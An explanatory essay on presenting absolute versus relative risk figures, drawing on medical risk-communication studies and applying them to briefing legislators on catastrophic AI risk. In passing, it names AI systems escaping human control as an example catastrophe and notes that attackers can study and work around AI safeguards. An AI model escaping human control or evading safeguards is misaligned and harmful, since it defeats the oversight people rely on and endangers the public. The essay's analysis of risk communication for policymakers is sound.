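# Absolute and Relative Figures in Briefing Policymakers on Catastrophic AI Risk

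## Absolute and relative risk, and the decisions they serve

An absolute risk is the chance that a given event happens to a given population in a given period, such as 2% per year. A relative risk is one absolute risk divided by another, as in "four times as likely". Medical researchers use both to report the effects of drugs and screening tests, and readers' choices can depend on which one they see.

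Both forms also appear in debates about catastrophic AI risk, meaning the possibility that AI systems cause, or help someone cause, harm on a very large scale. Common examples are biological weapons, cyberattacks on essential services and AI systems that escape human control. In September 2026, CBS News ran the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The same week, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described how members of Congress were reacting to warnings from inside Anthropic, the AI company where the researcher works. One House Democrat wanted to "act with urgency". The CBS headline gives an absolute risk but no time period, so someone who reads only the headline cannot tell whether the 10% covers the next ten years or the next hundred.

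### One example through all the measures

Cochrane is an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* explains the measures using the example of a drug for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Over three years, 10% of untreated people broke a hip, compared with 5% of people who took the drug every day. These two percentages are enough to calculate the other measures.

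- Absolute risk = people who have the event ÷ people in the group. It is 10% without the drug and 5% with it, over three years in both cases.
- Baseline risk = the absolute risk without the change in question. Here the change is the drug, so the baseline risk is 10%.
- Relative risk = risk with the drug ÷ baseline risk = 5% ÷ 10% = 0.5. People on the drug were half as likely to break a hip.
- Absolute risk reduction = baseline risk − risk with the drug = 10% − 5% = 5 percentage points.
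- Relative risk reduction = absolute risk reduction ÷ baseline risk = 5 ÷ 10 = 50%. Subtracting the relative risk from 1 gives the same answer.
- Number needed to treat = 1 ÷ absolute risk reduction = 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. Twenty people must take the drug for three years for one of them to avoid a fracture.
- Expected frequency = absolute risk × a fixed total. Out of 1,000 untreated people, 100 break a hip; out of 1,000 treated people, 50 do. Much of the medical literature calls this a natural frequency.

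"Cuts hip fractures by half" and "spares one person in twenty" therefore describe the same drug and the same trial. Cook and Sackett, in *The number needed to treat*, preferred that number for clinical decisions because they considered it more meaningful to doctors than relative measures. A Cochrane workshop listed among its drawbacks that it is sensitive to the baseline risk and depends on how long the study followed people, which is why "20" means little without "over three years".

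The relative figures also depend on which outcome is counted as the event. Suppose the drug's maker counts the people who do not break a hip. That share rises from 90% to 95%, which is still a difference of 5 percentage points but a relative gain of only about 6%. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, suggests, as a rule of thumb, counting the less common outcome as the event.

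### Why a relative figure needs its baseline

In a hypothetical group of younger people, the same drug lowers the three-year risk of a hip fracture from 2% to 1%.

| Measure | 10% falls to 5% | 2% falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Relative risk reduction | 50% | 50% |
| Absolute risk reduction | 5 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Number needed to treat | 20 | 100 |
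| Expected frequency, per 1,000 people | 100 falls to 50 | 20 falls to 10 |

Both relative measures stay where they were. The absolute risk reduction and the expected frequencies shrink by a factor of five, because the baseline did, and the number needed to treat grows by the same factor. Rearranging the definitions shows why:

absolute risk reduction = relative risk reduction × baseline risk

The equation has three quantities, and anyone who knows two can find the third. Someone who knows only that a drug "cuts risk by 50%" has one and can't work out the others. CEBM, the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine at Oxford, illustrates this with a trial of intensive insulin treatment, in which nerve damage fell from 9.6% of patients to 2.8%. That is a relative reduction of 71%, with 15 patients treated for each case prevented. If nerve damage were ten times as common, or a tenth as common, the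 relative reduction would still be 71%, but the number needed to treat would be 2 in the first case and 147 in the second.

Relative figures can make a small increase in risk sound large. In 1995 women in the United Kingdom heard that a newer generation of contraceptive pills raised the risk of life-threatening blood clots by 100%. Zacher, Berger-Höger and colleagues (2022) report in *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool...* that the risk had risen from 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. They link the warning to a loss of trust in the pill and a rise in abortions, and doubt that the absolute figures would have had the same effect.

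Researchers still have a good reason to report relative figures. A treatment's relative effect tends to be similar across groups of patients, while its absolute effect varies with each group's baseline risk. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk...* (Alonso-Coello, Carrasco-Labra and colleagues, 2013) therefore recommends taking the relative effect from the pooled trials, applying it to the baseline risk of each group a doctor might see, and stating the time period. Readers can't do this when the baseline is left out. The paper cites an analysis of leading medical journals in which 68% of trials and cohort studies gave no absolute risks in the abstract, and about half of those gave none anywhere in the article. Relative effects also may not be as stable for AI safeguards, because an attacker can study a safeguard and work around it.

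An absolute difference on its own can also mislead. Higgins and colleagues point out that a rise of 2 percentage points may be trivial when it takes a risk from 58% to 60% but important when it takes a risk from 1% to 3%. It is safest to give both absolute risks ("from 10% to 5% over three years") so that readers can calculate any other comparison they want.

Relative risk also has limits when the baseline is high or zero. If the baseline is 66%, the risk can rise to at most about one and a half times that, because it cannot exceed 100%. If the baseline is zero, relative risk is undefined, because the formula divides by the baseline. A type of catastrophe that could not happen without advanced AI has a baseline of zero, so its risk can only be given as an absolute figure. If the catastrophe could happen without advanced AI but never has, past events provide no baseline, and someone has to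 estimate one.

### Percent and percentage points

A percentage point is one step on the percentage scale. A fall from 10% to 5% is a fall of 5 percentage points, or 50 percent. Writers often drop the word "points", which changes the claim. Cochrane's explanation of the osteoporosis drug omits it and gives the benefit as 5% fewer people with a fracture. Read literally, that is a fall from 10% to 9.5%, which would make the drug nearly useless.

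Governments also confuse percentage points with percentages. In 2022 the British government announced on its web pages that National Insurance, a payroll tax, would rise by 1.25%. Full Fact's *Government website makes percentage error on National Insurance rise* found ten instances of the error. The rate was rising by 1.25 percentage points, from 12% to 13.25%, so someone who had paid £1,000 would pay about £1,104. A 1.25% rise would have made the bill £1,012.50.

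*How to spot spin and inappropriate use of statistics* (Bolton, 2010), a House of Commons Library guide, lists "percentage changes in percentages" and percentages given without absolute values as warning signs. Its example of the latter is a disease whose cases "increased by 200%" in a year, from one to three. Bolton also notes that authors may quote a relative risk reduction because it is the larger number.

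Risks are usually given as percentages, so a change stated as a percentage can be read in two ways. "The safeguard lowers the risk by 1%" could mean a fall from 2% to 1%, or from 2% to 1.98%. Stating the risk both with and without the safeguard removes the ambiguity.

### The figures in an AI briefing

Policymakers receive three kinds of figures about catastrophic AI risk: the chance of a catastrophe, the effect of a safeguard, and the result of a model evaluation. A safeguard is any measure that a developer adopts or a law requires to lower a risk from AI. A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. The sentences below are invented, and all concern the same imaginary cyberattack, which cuts off electricity to a million people for a week.

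| Kind of figure | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe | "The chance of such an attack is now 2% a year." | "AI has made such an attack four times as likely." |
| Effect of a safeguard | "Checking the identity of users would lower the chance from 2% to 1.2% a year." | "Checking the identity of users would cut the risk by 40%." |
| Result of a model evaluation | "With the model, 12 of 100 testers broke into a simulated control room; with a search engine, 4 of 100 did." | "Testers with the model were three times as likely to break in." |

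The two sentences in each row are consistent, but the relative one would also fit many other absolute figures. Here, "four times as likely" describes a rise from a baseline of 0.5% a year, but it would also describe a rise from one in four million to one in a million.

Even the evaluation's absolute figure, 12%, is the success rate of testers in a simulation, not the risk of a catastrophe. The gap of 8 percentage points between the two groups is the model's uplift, which is how much having the model improves people's performance at a harmful task. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) criticises the leading AI companies' safety policies for setting limits on models' capabilities, which are only a source of risk. To get from capabilities to risk, the paper starts with the risk from attackers who use little or no AI. It breaks that risk down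 into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does, and then estimates how AI changes each part.

The same evaluation result can correspond to very different absolute risks, depending on how often attacks are attempted. Suppose the 12% success rate held in real attacks. With one serious attempt every 50 years, an attack would succeed about once in 400 years. With ten attempts a year, more than one would succeed annually.

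### What each decision requires

Policymakers use these figures to decide quite different things, and a number that settles one question may be nearly useless for another.

A legislature has limited time, so when members decide whether AI risk deserves attention at all, they have to weigh it against dangers such as pandemics, wars and floods. For this they need the absolute risk over a stated period and the size of the harm, in units they can compare across those dangers. Murray and colleagues say that one of the main benefits of quantifying AI risk is that people can compare AI risks with one another and with better-studied risks in other sectors. A relative figure doesn't allow these comparisons, though it can be a useful warning. A risk that has quadrupled in a year may merit a hearing even while it is small, since it may quadruple again.

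Once a problem is on the agenda, policymakers have to choose which measure to fund or require. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists ranking efforts to reduce risk, in order to decide where resources go, as one of the standard uses of risk management. That ranking requires the absolute risk reduction from each option over the same period. Relative reductions give the same order if every option acts on the same baseline risk, but the options usually act on different dangers. For example, the identity checks in the table remove 40% of a 2% yearly risk, while a security rule might remove 90% of a 0.1% yearly risk. The checks remove 0.8 percentage points and the rule removes 0.09, so the checks reduce risk almost nine times as much, although the relative figures make the rule sound far better. If the two catastrophes would be equally bad and the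 measures cost the same, the checks are the better choice.

Costs and side effects are stated in absolute amounts, such as money or delayed products, so the benefit must be too. Alonso-Coello and colleagues call it "mismatched framing" when a report gives benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute ones, which makes the treatment look better than it is. The number needed to treat has a rough counterpart here, counted in years instead of patients. At a reduction of 0.8 percentage points in annual risk, a country would have to keep the identity checks for 125 years, on average, to prevent one attack. Whether the checks are worth keeping depends on how much harm the attack would do and how much the checks cost each year.

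Whether a system may be released depends on the risk that remains with all its safeguards in place, which a regulator compares with a limit. If the limit for the imaginary attack were 0.5% a year, a system that left the risk at 1.2% would fail despite the 40% reduction. Aviation already has such limits. Murray and colleagues cite the US rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. In Ziosi and colleagues' account of risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before anyone has analysed the risk.

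Some release decisions rest instead on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what existing tools and models make possible. This is also an absolute quantity, equal to the risk with the model minus the risk without it. A developer who reports that a new model "adds only 10%" to the risk has given a relative figure, and the regulator still needs the baseline risk to calculate the marginal risk.

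## What trials with doctors and patients found

Most experiments on absolute and relative figures come from medicine. Researchers typically describe a treatment to several groups of people, give each group the same result in a different format, and ask them how effective the treatment is or whether they would accept it. If the researchers assigned people to groups at random, a large gap between the groups' answers has to come from the format.

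### Cochrane's review of 35 studies

A 2011 Cochrane review pooled 35 such studies, which made 83 comparisons. The participants were health professionals and consumers. The reviewers also looked for studies of policymakers but found none.

The studies scored answers on different scales, so the reviewers converted each result into a standardized mean difference. This is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Relative risk reductions were more persuasive than absolute ones by 0.66. By a common convention, 0.5 is a moderate effect and 0.8 a large one. If participants rated their willingness to take a drug from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2 points, a difference of 0.66 would be a gap of about 1.3 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 75% of the people who saw the relative figure would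 be more willing than the average person who saw the absolute one, compared with 50% if the format made no difference.

The table gives the pooled results for treatments. Positive numbers favour the format named first, and the brackets hold 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Understanding | Perceived size of the effect | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative v absolute risk reduction | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) |
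| Relative risk reduction v number needed to treat | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) |
| Absolute risk reduction v number needed to treat | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) |

Relative figures made treatments look more effective and persuaded people more than absolute figures did, but people understood them no better. The estimate for understanding is imprecise, and its interval includes modest differences in either direction. The estimate for persuasiveness is much more precise, and the effect remained when the reviewers included only high-quality comparisons.

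People understood the number needed to treat, which Cook and Sackett had recommended for doctors, less well than either alternative. They also thought an effect was larger when it was presented as an absolute risk reduction than as a number needed to treat, but they were no more inclined to accept the treatment.

The review also found that people understood expected frequencies better than percentages, with a difference of 0.69. All the studies behind that figure concerned diagnostic and screening tests, so the finding may not apply to other kinds of risk.

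All the comparisons measured how participants answered questions about treatments, not whether they later took or prescribed anything. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality, partly because the studies used these answers as a substitute for behaviour. They were also unsure whether relative figures help people make decisions that fit their own values. Their firmest objection to giving relative figures alone was the logical one that readers can't fairly compare benefits with harms that way.

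### Reviews since 2011

Cochrane's search for studies ended in October 2007. A much larger review, published in two parts in 2025, covered patients and the general public but not health professionals. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) drew on 101 studies of how people respond to differences between probabilities. In 14 of the 17 findings that compared relative with absolute figures, the relative figure produced stronger intentions to act. In the other three, the difference was not statistically significant. The reviewers graded this evidence as strong.

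This evidence is not fully independent of Cochrane's, since several of the 14 findings come from papers published well before 2007. The same reviewers also graded as strong the evidence that relative figures make a treatment seem more effective, but that grade rests on two findings. They judged the evidence insufficient to determine whether the format affects trust in the information. Studies that track real behaviour were still rare. One followed patients for three months and compared types of graph, which made no difference to whether people kept to their medication or lifestyle changes.

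After 14 years, the effect on persuasion looks firmer, but the effect on understanding is about as unclear as it was. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) covered 53 relevant findings, but so few were comparable that it rated most of the evidence weak or insufficient. It found strong evidence that people do sums more easily with rates such as "12 in 100" than with percentages or with figures such as "1 in 8". However, participants in one large study answered questions about the difference between two risks better when they saw percentages.

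### Doctors and patients

I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* describes a postal survey that tested whether training protects doctors from the effects of framing. It covered 1,431 doctors in Geneva and 1,121 recent hospital patients, with response rates of 56% and 65%. Respondents read about an imaginary trial in which 6% of patients died on an old drug and 4% on a new one, which had more side effects. Each respondent saw the result presented in one of four ways and said whether the new drug was more effective.

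| What respondents read | Doctors who rated the new drug more effective | Patients who did |
|---|---|---|
| The new drug reduces deaths by a third | 94% | 89% |
| 4% die on the new drug, 6% on the old | 68% | 67% |
| 96% survive on the new drug, 94% on the old | 52% | 52% |
| All three statements | 70% | 71% |

None of the differences between doctors and patients was statistically significant. This surprised the researchers, who had expected doctors to be "more sophisticated than patients" and less easily convinced by a relative figure given without the absolute risk. Cochrane's reviewers also found no overall difference between professionals and consumers.

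The researchers used the group that saw all three statements as their benchmark and concluded that absolute mortality was the least biased single format. That benchmark is debatable, because the new drug did save more lives on the figures given, and one could argue that the 94% were right and everyone else was too cautious. Whichever answer is best, the same trial results should not persuade half of one group of doctors and nearly all of another just because they were presented differently.

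People who saw all three statements answered much like those who saw only the two death rates, so in this survey adding the relative figure to the absolute risks had little effect. But Benda and colleagues report a high-credibility experiment in which adding a relative reduction to a pair of percentages made the treatment seem more effective. Their general conclusion about intentions covers relative figures shown alone or "in combination with other statistics". A briefing that gives both formats lets readers check the comparison, but it may still leave them more impressed than the absolute figures alone would.

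A Swedish experiment found an even wider gap among doctors. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better* (Hagström, Gunnarsson and Rosenfeld, 2013) reports on five lectures to general practitioners between 2007 and 2009. The doctors imagined being a 55-year-old woman and used keypads to say whether they would take a drug. When told that it would cut her risk of dying from cardiovascular disease within ten years by 50%, 68% said yes. Shortly afterwards they were told that it would raise her chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, which is the same effect, and 18% said yes. In a second example, 86% accepted a drug described as lowering the risk of a cardiovascular event by 33%, while 16% accepted one described as raising the chance of avoiding it from 97% to 98%.

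The design has weaknesses, most of which Hagström and colleagues acknowledge. The same audiences answered both versions, always in the same order, and the second example reached only about 60 doctors. The wording also changes in two ways between versions, from a relative to an absolute figure and from falling ill to staying well. The Geneva survey separates those changes. Doctors' support for the new drug fell by about 25 percentage points when absolute death rates replaced the relative figure, and by another 16 when survival rates replaced death rates. So a good part of the Swedish gap probably comes from describing the chance of staying well instead of the chance of falling ill.

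*What do we know about communicating risk?* (Moore, Derry and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which patients with high blood pressure showed a similar pattern. Hardly any would have refused treatment after seeing its relative risk reduction, but 23% would have refused after seeing the absolute risk reduction, 32% after seeing the number needed to treat, and 56% after seeing an estimate of their own probability of benefiting.

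### Adding a baseline

The obvious remedy for a bare relative figure is to state the baseline risk with it, but many readers do not combine the two.

Sorensen, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2008), in *Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions*, tested this in interviews with 1,519 Danes aged 40 and over. Respondents imagined that their doctor had told them their risk of a heart attack was slightly increased and had offered them a daily pill that would cost them about £45 a year. The pill lowered the risk by 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 percent, depending on the group. Half the respondents also heard that 10 in 1,000 patients like them would die of a heart attack within three years.

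The size of the reduction made little difference. At 10%, 49% of people accepted the pill, and at every larger reduction between 58% and 60% did. Stating the baseline made no noticeable difference either, as 57% accepted with it and 58% without it. If the reduction applied equally to deaths, the weakest pill would have spared 1 person in 1,000 over three years and the strongest 6, yet respondents treated these as nearly the same offer. Even so, 76% of them said the size of the effect was not difficult to understand, and those people were more likely to accept. Sorensen and colleagues note that the baseline may have had no effect because everyone had already heard that the risk was "slightly increased". Someone who took those words to mean about 1% would have learned little from the baseline figure.

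People misread relative figures partly because they get the arithmetic wrong. In *Communicating Relative Risk Changes with Baseline Risk*, Bodemer, Meder and Gigerenzer (2014) told online participants that 30% of patients with diabetes had heart disease and that a new drug reduced the risk by 20%. Participants then chose whether the risk with the drug was 24%, the correct answer, or 10%, the result of subtracting 20 from 30. Only 54% chose correctly, when guessing would give about 50%. When the baseline was "300 of 1000" instead, 85% chose correctly. For a drug that raised the risk by 20%, 62% were right with the percentage baseline and 77% with the count. The count seems to help because readers can't subtract "20%" from it directly and have to work out 20% of 300.

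Professionals make a related error. In the *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*, dentists learned that 4% of untreated patients with gum disease would lose several teeth, and that treatment reduced this by 25%, or by 50% with antibiotics. Many concluded that treatment would save 25 or 50 in every 100 patients from losing teeth, when the correct numbers were 1 and 2. Slightly more of the other dentists, who were given absolute numbers, understood the benefit, but most were still wrong. Absolute figures don't help readers who ignore the baseline, but printing both resulting risks at least spares them the calculation.

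### Added risks and the 1995 pill warning

The experiments so far concern benefits, where a relative figure makes a treatment more attractive, but a relative figure for a harm frightens people away. This happened in Britain in 1995, when women heard that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots but not that the baseline risk was 1 in 7,000. Bodemer and colleagues note that the warning came from the country's medicines safety committee and compared the newer pills with the previous generation of pills, not with taking no pill.

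An experiment in Michigan two years later came close to a controlled test of that warning. *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication* (Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills, 2004) reports telephone interviews with 952 adults. Interviewers asked each person to imagine a friend who was very likely to get a crippling bone disease and could take a drug that greatly reduced the chance. At first, 67% would recommend the drug. Among respondents then told that it would "double her risk of breast cancer", the share recommending it fell by more than two-thirds. It fell less among those told that the risk would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

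Some respondents were told that the drug had the side benefit of cutting the risk of heart disease "by more than half", and others that it lowered the risk from 1 in 200 to 1 in 500. For this benefit, the format made no difference. Hembroff and colleagues suggest that people already had a roughly accurate idea of how common heart disease is, whereas they exaggerate the risk of cancer. If so, people who aren't told the baseline risk rely on their own estimate of it.

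By the end of the interview, everyone had heard about both side effects. The two look similar in size in relative terms, because the drug doubles the risk of breast cancer and more than halves the risk of heart disease, but in absolute terms it adds 1 case of breast cancer per 10,000 women and prevents 30 cases of heart disease. Twice as many people recommended the drug when both effects were given in absolute terms as when both were given in relative terms. Support was higher still, and close to its initial level, among those who heard the harm in absolute terms and the benefit in relative terms. That combination is the "mismatched framing" that Alonso-Coello and colleagues warn about.

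Benda and colleagues rated this experiment's credibility as low and left it out of their synthesis because it lacked significance tests. The experiment's paper does report a regression in which the format mattered for breast cancer but not for heart disease. The exact effect sizes still deserve some caution.

A more recent experiment measured what people assume when they aren't given the baseline risk. For *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (2026), Farmer, Freeman and colleagues worked with the BBC on a real news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment, a slight decline in memory and thinking. For a day in March 2019, the BBC's website showed some readers a version in which eating mushrooms lowered the risk by 50%, and others a version in which the risk fell from 19 in 100 people to 9 in 100. A total of 1,093 people completed a survey linked at the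 end of the story.

Readers of the relative version who had to guess the absolute risks were right on average, with median guesses of 17 and 9 in 100. But the typical individual error for the higher risk was 11 percentage points, and 97% of these readers did not give the correct figures. Readers of the absolute version who had to repeat its numbers typically made no error. The comparison is uneven, since one group had to remember numbers and the other had to infer them, but news readers are in the same position. Readers found the two versions equally interesting and about equally easy to understand. The respondents had chosen to take part, and four in five had a university degree.

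Farmer and colleagues doubt that the average guess would be as good for a rare or obscure risk, such as a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. They have reason to doubt it, because according to Moore and colleagues, Americans overestimate causes of death that kill fewer than ten people a year, such as botulism and fireworks, by a factor of nearly 100. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for designers of patient decision aids, also singles out small baselines as the case in which relative reductions seem larger than absolute ones. Catastrophic AI risks are even harder to guess, because a legislator who hears that AI has made some disaster four times as likely has no experience of such disasters to estimate the baseline from.

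### Choices and personal values

Even if relative figures persuade more people, those people may not be choosing badly. Absolute figures may lead people to turn down something they would value. Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, tried to find out by asking people about their values before showing them any results.

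The trial ran online from 2003 to 2005 with 2,978 participants, mostly from North America and Norway. They imagined having high cholesterol and deciding whether to take statins, which meant a daily pill and $50 a month. They rated how bad it would be to get heart disease, to pay that money and to take a pill every day, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers subtracted the scores for cost and pills from the score for heart disease. A higher result meant that a participant had more reason to take statins.

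Participants then learned what statins do, in one of six formats. All six were based on a ten-year heart disease risk of 6%, which statins reduce by 30%, or 1.8 percentage points. The formats were the relative risk reduction, the absolute risk reduction, the number needed to treat, the percentages with and without statins, expected frequencies, and the total number of tablets people must take to prevent one case. Of the participants shown the relative risk reduction, 74% chose statins, compared with 51% to 56% for the five absolute formats.

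In every group, people with higher scores were more likely to choose statins, so all six formats let people's values influence their choices. No absolute format did this better than the others. By the model's estimates, the relative figure raised acceptance by about 20 percentage points, whatever people's values were.

| Score for avoiding heart disease, minus the burden of treatment | Would take statins: relative format | Would take statins: absolute formats combined |
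|---|---|---|
| Low (25th percentile) | 66% | 46% |
| Middle (median) | 76% | 55% |
| High (75th percentile) | 84% | 63% |

People with low values scores who saw the relative figure were slightly more likely to choose statins than people with high scores who saw the absolute figure. The format affected choices at least as much as a large difference in what people said they cared about. The trial can't show which level of acceptance was right, because a values score doesn't imply a particular decision. Its participants were also unusually well educated, with 63% reporting at least 17 years of schooling, and the choice was hypothetical.

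After deciding, participants looked at all six formats and picked a favourite. Expected frequencies came first with 31%, followed by the relative risk reduction with 30%, while only 5% preferred the absolute risk reduction on its own. Of the people who had received expected frequencies, 86% said they understood the information well, compared with 73% to 78% in the other groups. These results give some support to using counts such as "60 in 1,000 without statins, 42 in 1,000 with them", though people's reports of their own understanding are weak evidence, as the Danish survey suggests.

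### The dispute over COVID-19 vaccine trials

Absolute figures can mislead as well. In 2021 a comment article in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, argued that reports of COVID-19 vaccine trials should give absolute risk reductions alongside the familiar relative ones. Full Fact's *Covid-19 vaccines are very effective* (2021) describes an Instagram post that listed the article's absolute figures, such as 0.8% for Pfizer, as the amount by which each vaccine lowered the chance of catching COVID-19, and concluded "So basically NO prevention". The post had mistaken a reduction in percentage points for a percentage reduction. Full Fact's *The Lancet didn’t say Covid-19 vaccines are only 1% effective* rejects a later claim that effectiveness had fallen from 98% to 1%.

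The table sets out the article's figures for the five vaccines. The last column divides the absolute reduction by the relative one.

| Vaccine | Relative risk reduction | Absolute risk reduction, in percentage points | Implied baseline risk in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | 95% | 0.84 | 0.9% |
| Moderna | 94% | 1.2 | 1.3% |
| Gamaleya (Sputnik V) | 90% | 0.93 | 1.0% |
| Johnson & Johnson | 67% | 1.2 | 1.8% |
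| Oxford–AstraZeneca | 67% | 1.3 | 1.9% |

The absolute figures are small because few people in any of the trials fell ill, with or without a vaccine. Pfizer's vaccine prevented the largest share of illness but has the smallest absolute reduction. AstraZeneca's has the largest absolute reduction because its trial had the most infection around it, so the absolute figures are a poor basis for choosing between the vaccines.

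The absolute reduction also depends on how long a trial runs. Gavi's *Why even a low efficacy COVID-19 vaccine could still be extremely useful* gives the counts from one analysis of the Oxford–AstraZeneca trial: 101 of 5,829 people (1.7%) fell ill without the vaccine, and 30 of 5,807 (0.5%) fell ill with it. That is an absolute reduction of 1.2 percentage points and a relative reduction of 70%. If the trial had run three times as long, with the same infection rate and lasting protection, about 5.2% and 1.6% would have fallen ill. The absolute reduction would have tripled to 3.6 points, while the relative reduction would have stayed at 70%.

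The hip-fracture drug did not have this problem, because "over three years" was a natural period for someone deciding whether to take it. People deciding about a vaccine in 2021 cared about more than the few months that a trial happened to cover. Marabotti points out in *Efficacy and effectiveness of covid-19 vaccine* that background risk varies between populations and over time, so an absolute reduction measured in one place and season may be badly wrong for another. The method that Alonso-Coello and colleagues recommend gives a more useful figure for a decision about the coming winter, by applying the vaccine's relative effect to the infection rate expected then.

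## How officials and elected politicians respond to numbers

Researchers have run far fewer experiments with officials than with patients, but in most of them officials reacted to the way a figure was presented much as other people do. This may be surprising, because officials and politicians decide for whole populations, with public money, and many have staff who can check a calculation. Most of the people in the experiments discussed above chose for themselves, or imagined doing so.

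### English health authorities

The closest test of how policymakers respond to relative and absolute figures is a postal questionnaire that Fahey, Griffiths and Peters (1995) sent to 182 members of 13 health authorities and similar bodies in the Anglia and Oxford region of England. These bodies decided which local health services to fund. Some members were executives, and others were non-executives, who sat on the board without running the organisation.

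The questionnaire covered two programmes, breast screening by mammography and rehabilitation for heart patients. It presented research results for each programme in four formats: the relative risk reduction, the absolute risk reduction, the share of patients who stayed free of the event, and the number needed to treat. Members rated their willingness to fund the programme based on each format. For both programmes, they were significantly more willing when shown the relative risk reduction than when shown the other formats. The gap was wider for mammography, which aims to prevent the rarer outcome.

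Simple arithmetic probably explains the wider gap. The table uses invented figures for two programmes that each lower a risk by 30%.

| Format | Common outcome | Rare outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without and with the programme | 15% falls to 10.5% | 0.1% falls to 0.07% |
| Relative risk reduction | 30% | 30% |
| Absolute risk reduction | 4.5 percentage points | 0.03 percentage points |
| Share who stay free of the event | 85% rises to 89.5% | 99.9% rises to 99.93% |
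| Number needed to treat | 22 | 3,333 |

As with the hip-fracture drug, the relative figure does not show the difference between the baselines, which here is 150-fold. The other formats can also mislead a board, because they make the second programme look almost worthless. If the programme reached a million people, it would prevent 300 events, which might well justify its cost. For rare outcomes, a board needs to know the size of the population as well as the absolute risk reduction.

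The survey's result agrees in direction with the 2011 Cochrane review by Akl, Oxman and colleagues. The review included no studies of policymakers, so the survey of health authorities is separate evidence. That evidence is limited, because the survey covered one English region three decades ago and members gave scores on paper instead of dividing a real budget. A board member who would fund both programmes in a questionnaire might still choose sensibly between them if there were money for only one.

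### How much value officials place on a larger effect

A second line of research first examines whether officials respond to the size of an effect at all. For *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) recruited US federal employees whose work involves interpreting evidence or funding programmes. Each employee read about six hypothetical programmes, usually of a kind their own department might run, and stated the most they would support spending on each one from the department's budget.

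The researchers randomly varied how many people each programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it changed something that matters in itself, such as vaccination, or only an intermediate step, such as clicking on a link. From these features they calculated each programme's impact in person-years. A programme that helps 5,000 people for two years, for example, has an impact of 10,000 person-years.

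They then estimated the elasticity of the officials' valuations, which is the percentage increase in what officials would pay for a programme when its impact rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 1, a programme with ten times the impact would be worth ten times as much to them. The officials' elasticity was 0.33. *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*, a summary by the Office of Evaluation Sciences, the government unit that ran the survey, gives a 90% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.45.

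According to the summary, an elasticity of 0.33 means that the valuation rises by 33% when impact doubles. That is a little too high, because an elasticity describes small changes, which compound. If the elasticity stays at 0.33, doubling the impact multiplies the valuation by 2^0.33, or about 1.26, a rise of 26%. Multiplying the impact by ten multiplies the valuation by only about 2.1.

Officials responded more to how long a programme's effects lasted (an elasticity of 0.58) than to how many people it reached (0.24). The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* introduces the study with the example of a vaccination programme that could reach either 1,000 people or 100,000. At an elasticity of 0.24, an official would pay about three times as much to reach a hundred times as many people.

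The officials may be responding reasonably, because they may value some things about a programme that don't depend on its size, such as the credit for launching it or the particular community it serves. Someone who cares about those things will not pay ten times as much for ten times the impact, even if they understand the figures.

Toma and Bell tested two aids to see whether confusion played a part. One placed two similar programmes side by side. The other, which they called an impact calculator, converted a programme's total cost into a yearly cost per person affected. For example, a programme that costs $1 million and helps 5,000 people for two years costs $100 per person per year. The calculator raised the elasticity by 0.20, even though officials could have done the division themselves, and the side-by-side view raised it by 0.26.

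The table converts these elasticities into dollar amounts for someone who would pay at most $1 million for a given programme. It includes 500 members of the US public who took part in a similar experiment.

| Participants and presentation | Elasticity | Most they would pay for ten times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation in proportion to impact | 1.00 | $10 million |
| Officials, no aid | 0.33 | $2.1 million |
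| Officials, impact calculator | 0.53 | $3.4 million |
| Officials, side by side | 0.59 | $3.9 million |
| Public, no aid | 0.21 | $1.6 million |
| Public, both aids together | 0.60 | $4.0 million |

If the officials' preferences alone explained the low elasticity, aids that added no facts should not have changed it much. Officials also reported more certainty about their answers when they had an aid. According to the World Bank article, members of the public most often answered "ten" when asked how much they thought people's valuations change if impact increases tenfold, but their own valuations changed by a factor of 1.6.

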